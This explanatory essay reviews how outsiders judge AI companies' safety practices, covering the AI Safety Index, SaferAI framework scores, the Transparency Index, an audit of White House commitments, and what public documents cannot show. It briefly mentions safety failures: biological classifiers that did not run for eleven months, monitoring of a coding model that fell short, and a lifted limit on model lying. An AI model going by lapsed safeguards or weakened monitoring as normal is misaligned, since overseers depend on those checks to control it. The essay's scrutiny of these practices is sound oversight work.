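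These numbers depend on many small judgements. Zhu made the final decisions, with help from Claude models made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study. No other person coded the changes independently. When two further Claude models coded a sample, their agreement with Zhu on whether a change was announced, vague or silent was about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. After Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, so the strict rate is safer to rely on.

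### Scoring companies against criteria

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has the broadest coverage of safety practices. The institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and arranged it under 37 indicators, ranging from tests for dangerous abilities to whistleblower protections. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the experts largely agreed on a C+ or were split between A and D.

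Five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai. xAI failed to answer for the first time since the index began. The index's indicators include answering the survey and endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. The index therefore partly measures whether a company cooperates with the institute and shares its views.

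Stelling and colleagues, working at the non-profit SaferAI, scored only the frameworks. Anthropic got 34% and OpenAI 33%, while the median of the twelve companies was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would get 51%. The researchers reviewed one another's scores and discussed them until few disagreements remained. They don't report how often they agreed, but they published their reasoning for all 780 scores, so anyone can dispute a particular score.

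The researchers disclose two weaknesses in their ratings. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, and the company has since dropped the unconditional promise to pause.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored thirteen companies on how much they disclose across 100 subjects, including training data, energy use and effects on the economy. The average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, though the researchers had also changed many of the indicators. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Because the index covers so much besides severe risk, IBM's lead is only weak evidence that it is the best at preventing a catastrophe.

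### Did companies keep their promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines the promises that sixteen companies made to the American government from 2023 onwards. It turns the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looks for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average company got a yes on 53% of the questions.

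Two of the researchers answered every question separately and agreed 76% of the time. Roughly half the final answers were yes, so two people answering at random would have agreed about half the time, which puts the real agreement only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to vague promises, such as "advancing privacy".

The scores for individual promises can be misleading. Eleven companies got zero for protecting model weights, but a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company with excellent security that it kept private would also get zero. Several companies got full marks for watermarking audio and images because they don't make either. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites what appears to be this study as showing that companies had the "lowest commitment" to securing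 weights, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

| Company | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Stelling and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | 34% | 80% |
| OpenAI | C | 33% | 83% |
| Google or Google DeepMind | C | 20% | 77% |
| Meta | D+ | 21% | 67% |
| xAI | F | 16% | Not included |

The three rankings broadly agree, except that Meta comes slightly ahead of Google DeepMind when researchers score only the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta makes more explicit commitments, while Google uses phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

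It can be hard even to count the companies that promised a framework at the Seoul summit and never published one. Stelling and colleagues name six, while *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) puts the number at eight out of twenty. Both counts include Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), which still had no published framework in the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

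### What documents cannot settle

Public documents are good evidence about wording and dates, but much weaker evidence about what happens inside a company. They show that xAI removed its limit on lying, that it published Grok 4's model card about six weeks after releasing the model, and that Z.ai's framework is missing.

Public documents may not show whether a company tested a model properly. On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that further evaluations had shown it was safe to release. Seven days after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with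 a separate model card, which led the project to suspect that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model from the start. Outsiders could see when the new card was published, but not what the further evaluations were or how well Google had run them.

Outsiders can't confirm from public documents that a safeguard is switched on. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index lists Anthropic's classifiers among the industry's constructive efforts, although its panel judged such efforts inadequate overall. A month after the index came out, Anthropic revealed that its biological classifiers had not run on its contractor platforms for eleven months. The institute could not have known this, and it acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

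Outsiders also usually cannot tell from public documents whether a risk level is right. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, has written, in a passage quoted in Model Republic, that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities. He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. He may well be right, but a company could publish the same level whether or not it gave in to the pressure.

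Outsiders can learn a little more by testing the products. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repeatedly questions models about more than 400 social issues and records what they refuse to discuss. It can detect unannounced changes in company policy. A similar system might detect weakened biological filters on a public product, but outsiders could not use it to test contractor platforms or models used only internally.

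### Two ways a score can mislead

A company might score well by writing detailed documents without being any safer. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher than others, so their index partly measures how much effort a company puts into documentation. Stelling and colleagues concede that a company could earn points for having thresholds even if it set them too high to flag any risk.

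But they also tried not to reward sheer volume. They ignored research papers and system cards, partly because large companies publish more of them, and gave lower scores for promises that a company "may" do something. Someone would need to compare the scores with what companies do internally to find out whether those that make clearer commitments also have safer practices.

A score can also make an open company look worse than one that discloses little. Zhu's measure does this unintentionally. It gives Anthropic a poor 67% for its account of version 3.0 but gives no rate to xAI, which disclosed the least, because xAI published no accounts to assess.

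The wider indexes do not seem to have this problem so far, because they give little or no credit for silence. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published embarrassing facts about themselves and still rank near the top, while xAI ranks near the bottom. An admission can still be used against a company. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex relied heavily on OpenAI's own statement that its monitoring fell short. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute also added an indicator for publicly reported safety incidents, which could penalise companies that report their own. Anthropic's disclosure about the contractor platforms came too late for the summer edition, so a later edition will be a better test of the indicator's effect.

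### Does anyone act on the disclosures?

People use the indexes. Wan and colleagues report that the first Transparency Index, from 2023, influenced the EU AI Act's transparency rules. When the researchers asked companies to submit reports the following year, the average company revealed new information on about seventeen subjects. Scores later fell, which suggests that this effect did not last. In the press, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led its coverage of the AI Safety Index with the commitments that companies had weakened.

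Responses to a particular risk level or logged change are harder to find. The clearest example is the Midas Project's complaint, which depended on OpenAI's rating of GPT-5.3-Codex as High. But California's attorney general has apparently announced no action over it.

The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release in June 2026. The Future of Life Institute reports that the order cited national security, but does not connect the order with Anthropic's published risk level. Officials may have relied on other information.

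It is unclear whether any investor or customer has acted on a published risk level. Investors could read in Anthropic's prospectus that the company had met its threshold for automated AI research, and enough of them still bought the shares. They may have considered the finding and accepted the risk, seen it as a sign of commercial strength, or not read that page.

California's requirement to justify changes has not clearly made changelogs more complete. Zhu's strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% for the five after it, but eight revisions are too few to judge the law by. The EU's AI Office is in a better position to act, because companies that sign the EU's code of practice must send it each new version of their framework within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the text changed. The office could compare the changelog with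 the new version and ask the company about any omissions.
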